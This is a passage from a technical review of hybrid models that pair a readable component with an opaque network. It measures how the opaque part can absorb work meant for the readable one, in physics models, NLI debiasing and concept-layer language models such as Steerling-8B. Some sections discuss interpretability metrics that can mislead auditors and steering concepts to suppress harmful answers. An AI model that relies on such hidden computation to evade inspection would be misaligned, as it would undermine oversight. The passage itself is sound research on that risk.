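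The published version of *Hybrid Predictive Model* adds a medical example with 12,907 patients, of whom 8.5% developed cardiovascular disease within ten years. Five rules handled 51% of patients, and the black box handled the other 49%. Each rule is listed with the number of patients it covers and their risk of disease. Together the rules account for at most about 4.4 cases of disease per 100 patients, so roughly half of the patients who became ill must have been among those left to the black box. This is close to the black box's 49% share of all patients, so this model did not send a disproportionate share of the disease cases to its opaque part.

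Wang and Lin point out that a readable weighted sum with 19 terms was more accurate than some of their medical hybrids. So whether the black box was necessary for its half of the patients depends partly on which readable models the developer was willing to consider. They give accuracy only for each hybrid as a whole, so it is unclear how many patients the rules missed and how many the black box missed.

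### Correctors that replace the simple model

Two teams working on natural language inference used error fitting for the opposite purpose, to put the more valuable computation into the corrector. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. The training data contain shortcuts. For example, when the two sentences share most of their words, "implied" is usually the right answer. A model that relies on this shortcut will wrongly infer "the lawyer visited the doctor" from "the doctor visited the lawyer".

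He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, first trained a simple model to make predictions using only shortcuts, such as shared words and negations. They froze it, added its scores to those of a larger network, and trained the network to make the combined prediction correct. After training, they used the network alone.

The simple model reduces the network's training signal on easy cases, so the network learns less from them. Suppose the network has no preference among the three answers, "implied", "contradicted" and "neither". Trained alone, it would get a signal of 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 towards the right answer. Trained with a simple model that already gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, it gets a signal of only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. When the simple model is wrong, the signal is stronger than usual.

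He and colleagues tested this on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat the shortcut. The network was BERT, a language model from 2018. The table gives its F1 score for pairs in which the first sentence does not imply the second. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model finds most such pairs and raises few false alarms.

| Type of pair | Ordinary training | Fitted to the shortcut model's errors |
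|---|---|---|
| Same words in a different order | 7.8 | 70.9 |
| Second sentence copied from consecutive words of the first | 0.4 | 41.2 |
| Second sentence is a complete clause of the first | 11.9 | 61.0 |

The shortcut model was right about 65% of the time on ordinary test data, but it never correctly labelled a HANS pair in which the implication failed. If the two parts had stayed together as a hybrid, the shortcut model would have seemed to produce most of the correct answers on ordinary data, but the ability to distinguish who visited whom would have been entirely in the corrector.

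The method also lowered accuracy on ordinary data, from 84.5% to 81.7% for BERT and from 72.2% to 58.8% for a weaker network. He and colleagues explain that the network learns less from cases the simple model already handles, which effectively shrinks its training data.

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used nearly the same method and found a smaller benefit. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 67.9%. Simply giving more weight to training cases that the shortcut model got wrong worked slightly better, at 69.2%. Results varied considerably between training runs. The improvement may therefore come more from emphasising the difficult cases than from adding two models together.

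Clark and colleagues also showed that a corrector's output may not make sense by itself. They added an artificial clue to each sentence pair, and a second marker that indicated whether the clue was reliable. The simple model received only the clue, while the network received both. When the marker showed that the clue was random, the network learned to cancel the simple model's contribution. In these cases, the network alone gave the answer suggested by the clue an average probability of only 22.5%, compared with 33% if it had ignored the clue. In a credit hybrid, a negative correction could similarly mean that the formula's score was too high, not that the network had found anything wrong with the applicant.

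Error fitting also depends on the simple model making mistakes in the training data. He and colleagues added a clue that revealed the right answer in some share of training cases, which they varied, but was random in the test. When it revealed the answer in 90% of training cases, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while the error-fitting ones lost at most about 5. When it did so in every case, the accuracy of both fell to chance. A shortcut model that fits every training case perfectly leaves no errors, so the corrector receives no gradient and learns nothing about cases where the shortcut will fail.

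## Trials on machines and physical systems

Physical systems offer a direct test for takeover because the transparent module's parameters, such as the mass of an arm or the speed of a wave, have true values outside the model, unlike the weights in a credit score. If a network takes over part of what the equations should compute, the fitted parameters will usually be wrong. A researcher can detect this by comparing them with measurements of the real object or, in a simulation, with the values that generated the data.

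A wrong parameter doesn't prove takeover, though. Fitting the equation of a frictionless pendulum to a real swing distorts the estimated period even without a network, because the period has to make up for the missing friction. To distinguish takeover from missing physics, a researcher needs to fit the equations with and without a network, both when the equations are complete and when something is missing.

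### The smallest correction that fits

*Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* reports such a comparison for three simulated systems. Its method, APHYNITY, adds a network to equations that describe how a system changes over time. Among all the combinations of equations and network that reproduce the data, it looks for the one with the least network output:

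minimise ‖network output‖, provided that equations + network fit the data

In practice, training minimises the size of the network's output plus λ times the prediction error. Because λ keeps growing while errors remain, a good fit eventually takes priority over a small network output.

The table gives the average error in the physical parameters. The reaction–diffusion system consists of two substances that spread and react with each other.

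| System | Equations alone | With an unrestricted network | With the smallest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction–diffusion, reactions missing | 67.6% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Reaction–diffusion, complete | 0.17% | 25.4% | 0.096% |
| Wave, damping missing | 10.4% | 0.51% | 0.31% |
| Wave, complete | 1.38% | 0.71% | 0.70% |
| Pendulum, friction missing | 13.2% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Pendulum, complete | 0.45% | 4.65% | 0.39% |

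The rows with complete equations show the effect of takeover alone, since the equations leave almost nothing for a network to learn. An unrestricted network raised the parameter error about tenfold for the pendulum and about 150-fold for the reaction–diffusion system. It did no harm in the wave system, so takeover isn't inevitable even when nothing prevents it.

When the equations were incomplete, every kind of network improved the parameters, because fitting no longer distorted them to account for effects the equations couldn't express. An opaque module can therefore make the transparent one more accurate.

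The worst case of takeover involved very little network output, so the size of the network's correction would not have revealed it. With the complete reaction–diffusion equations, the squared size of the unrestricted network's output was 0.015, compared with 75 when the reactions were missing. Yet the parameters were off by a quarter on average, three times the error with the reactions missing. One possible reason is that the complete equations include a constant of only 0.005, which a network can absorb with a tiny output.

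### Conditions for a unique answer

The smallest correction is useful for finding parameters only if it is unique. Each setting of the parameters gives a version of the equations, which can be pictured as a point in space, with the true behaviour of the system as another point. The smallest correction is the shortest line from the true point to the set of equations. If the equations form a straight line or a flat plane, exactly one point is always nearest. If they form a circle with the true point at its centre, all the points on the circle are equally near, and the data cannot determine the parameters.

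A smallest correction is guaranteed to exist if the set of possible equations is proximinal, meaning that every point outside the set has at least one nearest point in it. If the set is Chebyshev, meaning that there is exactly one nearest point, the smallest correction also gives a single version of the equations. When size means the root mean square, every closed convex set (one without holes, dents or missing edges) has both properties. All the equations in the APHYNITY experiments met this condition.

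Even a unique answer can be wrong. To illustrate the method, the paper uses a simplified pendulum with strong friction, whose acceleration is −2 × angle − 2 × speed. The physical equation contains only −a × angle, so the true value of a is 2 and the network has to supply the rest:

correction = (a − 2) × angle − 2 × speed

The paper concludes that the correction is smallest at a = 2, which would be correct if angle and speed were uncorrelated in the data. In a swing that dies out, they are correlated. The pendulum moves towards its resting position more than away from it, so the speed tends to have the opposite sign to the angle, and part of the friction looks like a force that depends on the angle. For the motion in the paper's example, followed until the pendulum stops, the correction is smallest at a = −2/3, a value at which gravity would push the pendulum away from its resting position.

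The parameter error in the experiments was only 4%, possibly because friction was much lighter there. But more data of the same kind would not remove this bias, because the method attributes to the equations any effect they can reproduce, even one with a different physical cause.

### Penalising only the overlap

APHYNITY penalises all network output, including the part that the equations cannot produce. *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control* (2022) proposes penalising only the output that the physical model could also produce. Kon and colleagues tested this penalty on a hospital X-ray machine, which makes 3D images during surgery by turning an X-ray source and detector to a series of positions.

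The machine's controller calculates in advance the motor voltage that a planned movement will require, and a simple feedback controller corrects whatever error remains. The physical model is an equation of motion:

voltage = inertia × acceleration + gravity term + damping × speed

The equation leaves out a cable that pulls on the machine in some positions, and friction that changes with the angle. Kon and colleagues understood these effects only roughly, so they used a network with two layers of 30 units to model them.

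The network receives the planned angle, speed and acceleration, so it can easily produce a term like "damping × speed". To discourage this, Kon and colleagues first fitted the equation alone. They worked out which voltage patterns the equation could produce on the training movements if its mass, inertia and damping changed. During joint training, they projected the network's output onto those patterns and added 0.1 times the square of the result to the loss.

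| Model | Typical voltage error | Largest voltage error | Typical network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation alone | 0.321 V | 1.131 V | none |
| Hybrid with the penalty | 0.038 V | 0.842 V | 0.325 V |
| Hybrid without the penalty | 0.046 V | 0.711 V | 1.410 V |

Typical values are root mean squares. The two hybrids were about equally accurate on typical movements, but the network's output was more than four times as large without the penalty. With the penalty, its output was almost exactly as large as the error that the equation left when fitted alone, as we would expect if the network modeled only what the equation could not. If the network without the penalty modeled the same amount of this remainder, about 95% of its mean squared output was in patterns that the equation could have produced.

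This is takeover on a real machine, and the penalty removed most of it without reducing typical accuracy. But the study compares voltages and does not check the fitted parameters against measured ones. Some of those parameters could be wrong even without a network. In this equation, doubling the mass, halving its distance from the axis and adjusting another inertia term to compensate would leave every predicted voltage unchanged. The penalty can make the model rely more on the equation, but it cannot distinguish between these sets of parameter values.

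The cable acts partly like extra inertia, so the fitted inertia includes some of the cable's effect as well as the arm's inertia.

### Average errors and the moments that matter

In live tests on a new movement, the equation reduced the machine's average position error from 0.402 degrees with feedback alone to 0.095 degrees. Adding the network reduced it further, to 0.020 degrees. The largest error barely fell, from 0.279 to 0.269 degrees. It occurred when the machine started moving from rest, possibly because its parts stick before they slip.

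Kon and colleagues also mention using the predicted voltages to detect collisions. If the motor suddenly needs much more force than the controller predicted, the arm may have hit something. In that use, the network would be part of a safety-relevant computation.

They did not test such an alarm, but their voltage errors suggest how much the network would help. To avoid false alarms, the threshold has to be above the largest error in normal operation. The network made the typical error about eight times smaller but reduced the largest error only from 1.131 to 0.842 volts, so the threshold could be only about a quarter lower. The largest error of the hybrid without the penalty was 0.711 volts, so the less readable model might even be better for this purpose. One extreme value from one dataset is weak evidence, but here too the average error is a poor guide to safety.

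### A crank and a hidden spring

In *Neural Network Augmented Physics Models for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics*, De Groote, Kikken and colleagues (2019) restricted a network mainly through its inputs. They studied a motor that turns a crank, which pushes a slider back and forth. The equations covered the moving parts but not the friction and spring forces on the slider. The network predicted the missing force from the slider's position and speed, and the equations used that force to calculate the motion.

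De Groote and colleagues trained the network and the physical parameters together, so they had to check that the network "does not completely take over". They first analysed which parameters affected the motion in distinguishable ways. For example, they could not estimate the crank's length and the slider's mass together, but they could estimate either one along with the motor's inertia and damping. They then repeated the training from starting values up to 50% too high or too low, and the parameters that could be estimated together converged.

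The network's inputs probably helped. Suppose the slider has the same position and speed at two moments, but the motor applies more torque at one of them. The network predicts the same force both times, so only the equations can account for the difference in acceleration, and they need the right inertia to do so. The network in the X-ray controller receives the acceleration as an input, so it can imitate inertia much more easily. A developer can thus prevent some takeover without a penalty term by withholding inputs that the network doesn't need for the leftover work.

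De Groote and colleagues also checked what the network had learned. They replaced it with two networks, one that received only the position and one that received both position and speed. The second could learn anything the first could, so they put a small penalty on its output. After training, the first network's output closely matched the separately measured spring force, and the second had learned a friction force that depended on the direction of movement. When they removed the spring from the machine and repeated the experiment, the first network's output fell towards zero.

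This is unusually good evidence that a network learned only what the rest of the model left out, because the experimenters could physically remove what it was supposed to have learned. The machine was also simple, with few unknown parameters and a single missing force. De Groote and colleagues warn that in more complex cases a flexible network can take over the identification of the parameters, so the solution is no longer unique.

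### Equations chosen from data

In the trials described so far, people wrote the equations and training only set their parameters. Some newer methods also choose the equations' terms. They start with a library of candidate terms, such as x, x² and sin x, and eliminate most of them with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. *OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) shows that this penalty causes takeover even if another penalty keeps the network's output small.

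In their example, the truth is the sum of two terms from the library, each with a coefficient of 1, so the equations could be exactly right without the network. Suppose the penalty on the coefficients has a weight of 0.5 and the penalty on the network's squared output has a weight of 1. The best solution has coefficients of 0.5, and the network supplies another 0.25 of each term. The penalty on the coefficients grows with their size, so shifting part of each term to the network lowers the total loss. APHYNITY's argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that nothing else pulls the equations away from their best fit.

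Richter and Kilbertus instead penalise overlap between the network and every term in the library. In their example, a strong enough penalty reduces the network's contribution to zero. The equations are still incorrect, however, because the first penalty continues to shrink the coefficients, which rise only to 0.75.

They tested it on a simulated pendulum with three forces that were not in the library. The score for finding the right terms (maximum 1) was 0.61 with a penalty on the network's size and 0.93 with the penalty on overlap. The average number of terms fell from 6.8 to 3.6. In one test under unfamiliar conditions, the error in the predicted rates of change fell more than a hundredfold. But under familiar conditions, the error in the predicted motion was about 12 times larger. In another unfamiliar test, the errors of all the methods were about as large as the motion itself. The benefit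 also shrank when the data were very noisy.

Other researchers have tried to build the separation into the model. Györök, Hoekstra and colleagues (2025) still use a penalty in *Orthogonal projection-based regularization for efficient model augmentation*. They point out that black-box models spend much of their training on behaviour that the laws of physics already describe. In *Orthogonal-by-construction augmentation of physics-based input-output models*, Györök, Schoukens and colleagues (2025) later removed the overlap from the model's structure, so both parts can train together while the estimated physical parameters stay unique.

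### The price of restraint

Preventing a network from taking over what the equations model can also prevent it from correcting their errors. *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning* tests this with a simulated pendulum that a motor pushes back and forth. The physical model is linear, which is accurate only for small swings. If the motor's push follows a sine wave, a linear model always responds with a wave of the same frequency. The residual module, which here consists of polynomials and a linear filter instead of a neural network, can respond to such a push only at three, five or more times that frequency, so it cannot imitate the physical model.

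With medium pushes, the correction cut the mismatch on new data from 12.45% to 6.25% of the pendulum's motion. Refitting the physical model's damping after adding the correction changed the damping by less than 0.05%, so the correction had not disturbed the physical model.

When pushed hard, the pendulum swung over the top, a motion that a linear model cannot represent. The mismatch was 88.76% for the physical model and 81.83% for the hybrid. An unrestricted network could have fitted this motion much better, but the paper presents the hybrid's poor fit as an advantage, because a good fit would have hidden that its physics was wrong.

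Whether an obvious failure is an advantage depends on what the model is for. It helps a scientist who is testing a theory of pendulums. A controller that has to keep a machine stable needs an accurate prediction or, failing that, a fallback for when the model breaks down. An unrestricted network might provide the prediction, but then the opaque part would produce nearly all of it in the most dangerous situation.

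The proof of separation also covers only pushes that follow a pure wave of one chosen strength. The correction was trained and tested on irregular pushes, for which nothing guarantees that the residual module and the physical model will produce different patterns.

### Frozen equations and a silent start

A simpler way to protect the equations is sequential training, which Carli and colleagues used for their model of electric trucks and charging stations. They chose polynomial terms from a library by penalizing large coefficients and repeatedly deleting terms with small ones. To keep the equations plausible, they allowed only 10 of the 30 possible connections between sectors of the model. Then they froze the equations and added a network whose final-layer weights started at zero, so the hybrid initially made the same predictions as the equations.

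Freezing prevents the network from changing the coefficients. The silent start has a weaker effect, because the earlier layers have ordinary random weights and the final layer can learn at full speed from the first step. As Carli and colleagues trained the model on longer periods, the size of the network's output relative to the equations' output rose from 0.0036 to about 0.14.

Some of that output may be takeover, because the penalty shrinks the polynomials' coefficients and leaves the network to fit part of what the polynomials could have fitted. Shrinking the coefficients and then fitting an unrestricted network is a procedure that Richter and Kilbertus explicitly exclude from their guarantee. Carli and colleagues then unfroze the equations and trained both parts together to improve accuracy, which removed the protection that freezing had given. They do not report how much the coefficients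 changed at this stage.

The hybrid was least reliable where the equations depended most on the network. The quantity with the largest error in training, about 4%, had an error of 30% in new scenarios. Carli and colleagues attribute the larger error to a sudden switch in capacity, which the equations leave to the network. For 9 of the 12 quantities, the hybrid still explained more than 97% of the variation.

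*Model Augmentation for thermo-mechanical hysteretic dynamics* (2026) applies a frozen model to a structure that deforms as its temperature changes. The model's equations are correct as long as all the supporting pillars stick to the surfaces they touch. Once a pillar slips, the deformation depends on what happened earlier, which the equations don't account for, so the hybrid adds memory as well as networks. An engineer can read the equations to find out whether the structure will behave normally, but has to rely on the opaque part to know what happens after a slip.

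### Limits on corrections in control

A controller acts on its predictions, so a bad correction can cause damage before anyone inspects it. One precaution is to keep a trusted controller and limit what a network can add to its commands. In residual policy learning, for example, a robot keeps its existing controller, and a network learns by trial and error what to add to the controller's commands.

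The limit should apply to the network's output rather than its weights, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the output. *Interpretable Augmented Physics-Based Model for Estimation and Tracking* (2025) limits the output in a model that tracks moving objects. Earlier versions of the method kept the parameters close to reference values, but the new version requires each prediction to stay within a set absolute or relative distance of the physical model's prediction.

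A simple example shows what such a limit can guarantee in control. Suppose a robot drifts off its planned path by a distance e, and its controller reduces that distance at a rate of k times e per second. A network adds a correction r:

rate of change of e = −k·e + r

If r cannot exceed ε, the robot eventually stays within ε/k of its path, whatever the network has learned. With k = 2 per second and ε = 0.1 metres per second, that distance is 5 centimetres.

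Another kind of limit applies to the network's sensitivity, meaning how much its output can change when its input changes. Suppose r depends on e and changes by at most 0.5 metres per second for each metre of drift. Two robots that start at different distances from the path will still approach each other at a rate of at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 times their separation per second, so the network cannot make the motion unstable. But a constant correction of 1 metre per second, which has zero sensitivity, would hold the robot 50 centimetres off its path. A limit on the size of the correction would bound this offset.

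Neural Lander, a 2019 system for landing drones, uses a neural network to predict the air forces near the ground that the drone's physical model leaves out. The designers limited the network's sensitivity, which allowed them to prove that the controller remains stable.

Both guarantees depend on the trusted controller behaving as the equations assume. If a worn motor halves k, the 5 centimetres become 10. Even a correction within the limit could make a robot hit an obstacle it would otherwise have passed with 4 centimetres to spare. A small correction can likewise reverse any decision near a threshold. In an example from Biparva and colleagues, shifting one input from 1.5 to 1.596, and the other by even less, reversed a decision tree's answer.

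A tighter limit reduces this danger but also prevents the network from making large corrections when needed. On the X-ray machine, the equation's voltage was off by as much as 1.131 volts. A limit of 0.5 volts, though above the network's typical output, would have been too low to correct that error. An engineer who sets the limit from typical corrections could therefore leave the network unable to fully correct the equation when it is most wrong.

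## Measurements on language models built with a concept layer

Developers can give a language model a readable part by adding a layer of concepts just before the output, although language models have no masses or wave speeds to check against the real world. The most thoroughly measured example is Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Madsen and colleagues, who built it, published many of their experiments, including some that went badly.

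Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer, the standard type of network for language models. For each position in a text, the transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary model would use h directly to score every candidate token. Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

h = k + u + e

The known part, k, comes from 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing", that an automated system labelled in the training text. The discovered part, u, comes from 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. Small networks estimate how active each concept is, and the layer multiplies that estimate by the concept's list of numbers. It adds up the results for the known concepts to get k and for the discovered concepts to get u. The residual is what remains, e = h − k − u.

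### A split that always adds up

The residual is computed by subtraction, so the three parts add up to h however good or bad the concepts are. Suppose one of the numbers in h is 10, and the known and discovered concepts supply 3 and 5, which leaves a residual of 2. If the known concepts supplied a nonsensical −4 instead, the residual would be 9, the sum would still be 10, and the model would choose the same token. The formula alone therefore doesn't make the model use its concepts.

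Madsen and colleagues create that pressure through training. One loss term trains the known concepts to match their labels. Another trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the true known concepts, which shrinks the residual. An "independence loss" penalises correlation between k and u, so that the discovered concepts don't duplicate the known ones. Training also randomly drops parts of the residual, so the output layer learns to work without them.

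Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept layer across a wide range of compute, and found that the layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Because the sum is exact, the output layer still receives all of h, so this result does not show that the concepts could replace h.

Training on language can also change what the concepts mean. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones during pretraining, the main phase of training. In small test models, they tried phasing out this replacement early. The language loss stayed the same, but the tokens that each concept promotes matched the concept's name less well. A language model rated this match on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was about 3.7 when the labelled concepts stayed in use half of the time, and about 2.6 when the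 replacement was phased out.

### The concepts' share of the output

Concept contribution, the concepts' share of the output's magnitude, rose from 62% to 85% during pretraining. It reached 87.6% after mid-training, a shorter second phase, and 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions. The residual's share therefore fell from 38% to 11%.

These figures combine known and discovered concepts, so they don't show how much of the output comes from concepts that had labels before training.

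One experiment suggests that the discovered concepts contribute substantially to predictions. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues compressed these concepts' lists of numbers to about one-fifteenth of their original size. In a test model with about 1.5 billion parameters, this lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80 without hurting language performance. Since only the discovered concepts were compressed, the residual's share seems to have doubled because those concepts could contribute less.

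After compression, all the discovered concepts are combinations of the same 256 patterns, so u can vary in at most 256 of the 4,096 dimensions of h. Outside those dimensions, the residual has to supply everything the known concepts don't cover. Here a design choice moved computation into the residual, and further training could not move all of it back.

Madsen and colleagues also report that concept contribution rises with compute, which would mean that larger models rely less on the residual. They fitted curves to a series of smaller models and extrapolated to Steerling-8B. A curve based on compute alone predicted a concept contribution of 0.915, but the measured value was 0.876. The residual therefore supplied 12.4% of the output, about 46% more than the predicted 8.5%.

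Their curves give different predictions for still larger models. The compute-only curve rises towards 1, with the residual's share shrinking by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute, but it explains only half of the variation among the small models, and the 90% confidence interval for its ceiling runs from 0.85 to 1. Another curve, which treats model size and the amount of training text separately, explains 88% of the variation and levels off at 0.864, with an interval from 0.852 to 0.882. If that curve is right, the residual's share will stay near 12% or more however large the model, unless developers change the design or the training.

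### Two tests without the residual

In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, Guide Labs reports that switching off the residual in the trained model had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks.

A test by Madsen and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. They trained a small model with no residual, so its output had to come from k + u alone. Its language loss was clearly worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four endings to a passage, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for a similar model with a residual. Guessing would score 25%, so removing the residual lost almost half of the improvement over guessing.

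Both results can hold because the residual may help a model learn but be unnecessary once the model is trained. With the residual in place, the transformer can learn much as it would in an ordinary language model, while the concepts gradually come to reproduce h. If they reproduce it well by the end of training, removing the residual changes little. A model that never had a residual depends on that reproduction from the start, so any flaw in it limits the model's predictions.

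Steerling-8B also learned from far more tokens, 1.35 trillion compared with at most 30 billion for the small models, so the small models' concepts had much less time to learn to reproduce h. The training method may have put the model without a residual at a further disadvantage. In more than half of the training steps, the method replaced the discovered concepts' output with the exact remainder of h, so the model did most of its learning with nearly complete information that it lacked when Madsen and colleagues tested it.

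An earlier version of the design, presented in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. The discovered concepts had to account for everything that the known ones missed. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo found that their models learned almost as well as ordinary ones, and said that interpretability imposes a "fixed tax". They describe every discovered concept as having its own list of numbers, so the later compression may explain why removing the residual did more harm in the experiment by Madsen and colleagues.

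Judging by the benchmarks, Steerling-8B's residual does little that its concepts can't do. But a benchmark score can stay the same when some answers become right and others become wrong. Most of these tests are also multiple-choice, so a small shift in the model's scores for the options often doesn't change which one it picks. In a long generated text, by contrast, one changed token can alter everything that follows.

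### Overlap late in training

For the first two thirds of pretraining, the known and discovered concepts remained largely uncorrelated. Then the independence loss rose sharply, peaked at about 2.7 and ended at 1.9. When the two sets of concepts overlap, the division between them becomes arbitrary, because content can move from one to the other without changing a prediction. A known concept may then seem unimportant because discovered concepts supply part of its contribution.

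Madsen and colleagues blame two changes in the training schedule. Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens, and the share of tokens hidden eventually reached about 80%, which left little context. Over the same period, the model relied increasingly on predicted concepts instead of labelled ones. This explanation is based on the timing of the changes, and the smaller test models had not shown the problem.

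During mid-training, the developers gradually stopped using labelled concepts in the model's predictions, which exposed a gap in the independence loss. This loss compared the known concepts only with the discovered ones, whose output passed no training signal back to the transformer. It therefore did nothing to prevent the transformer from duplicating the known concepts in the residual.

To close the gap, Madsen and colleagues added a penalty on correlation between the residual and the known concepts. They also raised the residual's dropout rate from 10% to 30% and limited each prediction to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts. The independence loss fell by 19%, to 1.55, and concept contribution rose slightly. Accuracy also improved on every benchmark they tracked, probably because they had switched to better training data and hidden fewer tokens. They made all these changes in the same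 run, so we can't tell how much each one helped.

After training on instructions with the same penalties, the improvement in independence disappeared. The independence loss rose to 2.86, higher than at any earlier reported stage, while concept contribution and the match between concepts and their names both improved. An auditor who tracked only those two measures would have concluded that the model was becoming easier to read, even though it was becoming less clear which concepts determined its outputs.

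The overlap also complicates the claim that larger models separate their concepts better. Among the small models, the independence loss fell with scale, but the trend was clear only after a final training phase that reduced the loss by a factor of three to ten. For Steerling-8B, the compute-only curve predicted a loss of 2.16, and the curve with separate terms for model size and training text predicted 0.62. The measured loss was 1.55, between the two predictions.

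### Steering with named concepts

A developer can also test a concept by steering, which means strengthening the concept and checking whether the text changes accordingly. Madsen and colleagues did this by adding a concept's list of numbers to the transformer's internal state while Steerling-8B was generating text. A language model gave the text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The table gives averages over 72 randomly chosen concepts and combines the two ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low.

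| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but produced much worse text. About a third of the less common concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly Madsen and colleagues pushed them. They attribute both problems to the absence of such changes during training.

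They therefore added four short phases of steering practice to mid-training. These phases trained the model to activate a concept when its numbers appeared in the internal state, and to favour tokens typical of that concept. In a controlled comparison, the practice raised the combined rating from 1.09 to 1.19 without reducing benchmark performance much. But steering the final mid-trained model worked only about as well as naming the concept in a prompt had worked before mid-training.

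Steering can succeed even if the named concept has no effect on the output. The output layer receives all of h, so numbers added to the transformer's internal state can also affect the output through the discovered concepts or the residual. If the model starts writing about publishing, the "publishing" concept may not have caused the change. A stricter test would change the concept's activity directly in the concept layer and keep the rest of h fixed.

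### A layer trained to forget the concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether an unnamed layer takes over work from named concepts. The researchers added a small layer of named concepts alongside a layer of unnamed units to the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3. Both layers feed the final scores for the next token. The concepts were the categories of each dataset, such as "sport" and "business" for news articles.

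Sun and colleagues expected the output to rely too much on the unnamed units, so they used adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from those units. They trained a simple classifier to identify the concept from the unnamed units, while training the units so that the classifier would give every concept the same probability.

They then set one concept to a high value, set the others to zero, and had the model write 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier checked whether the text belonged to the chosen category. The table shows how often it did.

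| Dataset | Random guessing | Ordinary training | Trained to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| News articles | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 7% | 21% | 76% |

The concept layer could control the category in most cases, but ordinary training often left it with little influence. The unnamed units seem to have taken over its role, but only partly, since control through the concept layer was better than guessing even without adversarial training, and twice as good as guessing on news articles.

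The concept layer's accuracy at identifying a text's category did not reveal the problem, because it differed by at most half a percentage point with and without adversarial training. A concept can therefore predict a category almost perfectly and still have little effect on what the model writes.

Adversarial training made some of the text less fluent. It roughly doubled the perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to another language model, from 59 to 116 for film reviews, but changed it much less on the other datasets. The method also removes only information that a linear classifier can detect, so the unnamed units could still encode the concepts in a more complicated way. Such encodings survived linear penalties in Zabounidis and colleagues' image models.

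### When an intervention fails

If changing a concept does not change the generated text, the model may not be using the concept, or the developer may have changed it in a way the model can't process. Bing and Shao (2026) separate these possibilities in *The Illusion of Control* by testing several interventions on the same trained models.

Their models represent each attribute of a restaurant review, such as its sentiment or tense, by a list of 32 numbers. The lists for all the attributes form a "code", which guides the language model as it writes. Classifiers can read the attributes from the code. To request a positive review in the past tense, a developer needs a code with those attributes. The obvious method is to adjust the numbers until the classifiers give the desired answers.

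This method satisfied the classifiers but failed to control the text, and none of the training measurements had indicated a problem. Across four language models, the reviews had the requested attributes 41% to 47% of the time, compared with 42.5% for guessing. Some of the text consisted only of repetition.

Bing and Shao found that the adjusted codes were unlike any the models had seen in training. In two models they examined, the adjusted codes were more than three times as far from the centre of the training codes as the codes of real reviews were, after allowing for normal variation. In one of these models, the adjusted codes disturbed the internal state about 40 times as much as normal codes did.

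They then trained a small network to predict the average code for each combination of attributes. Using these codes raised the same language models' accuracy to between 55% and 76% on requested combinations that had not occurred in training. The models could therefore use their concept codes, and the first intervention had failed because of how it changed those codes.

The same problem may affect other steering tests. Sun and colleagues set the chosen concept to 100, whatever its normal range, so their figures for ordinary training might understate how much the model uses its concepts. But the same value worked much better after adversarial training, so an extreme value alone cannot explain the failures.

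Bing and Shao's codes also contain much more than the named attributes. Codes for reviews with the same attributes differed from each other more than the average codes for different attribute combinations did. A classifier may correctly label a code "positive", but a person who sees only that label misses most of what the code passes to the language model.

### Harmful requests

Guide Labs has come closest to testing safety in an experiment in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). The experiment used a version of Steerling-8B that had not been trained to refuse requests for help with weapons, self-harm and other dangerous subjects. The model gave harmful answers to 80% of these requests. Guide Labs then suppressed the concepts that were active in harmful answers, or copied the pattern of concept activity from a refusal such as "I cannot help with that." This reduced the rate of harmful answers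 to 29%.

The experiment shows that changing the concept layer can prevent many harmful answers, but not that named concepts produced those answers. Copying in the activity pattern of a refusal replaces the concept layer's content, so it could cause a refusal regardless of which part of the model produced the harmful answer. The remaining 29% could be due to the residual, to discovered concepts that Guide Labs did not suppress, or to a poor choice of intervention.

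The post gives no figure for how often the same method blocks harmless requests. It compares the result with that of a Llama model of similar size trained on 10,000 corrective examples, which still gave more harmful answers. But that was a different model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer.

Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with separate concepts for recognising harmful requests and for giving harmful or harmless replies. Here too, detection was more reliable than control. The chatbot recognised harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, but its replies followed the chosen harmful or harmless setting only 91% of the time.

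A tester could check whether Steerling-8B's residual performs safety-relevant computation by giving the instruction-trained version the same dangerous requests with only the residual switched off, then counting how many refusals become harmful answers. The tester could then repeat this with only the discovered concepts switched off. None of the Steerling-8B experiments described here includes such a count.

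### What a named concept leaves unexplained

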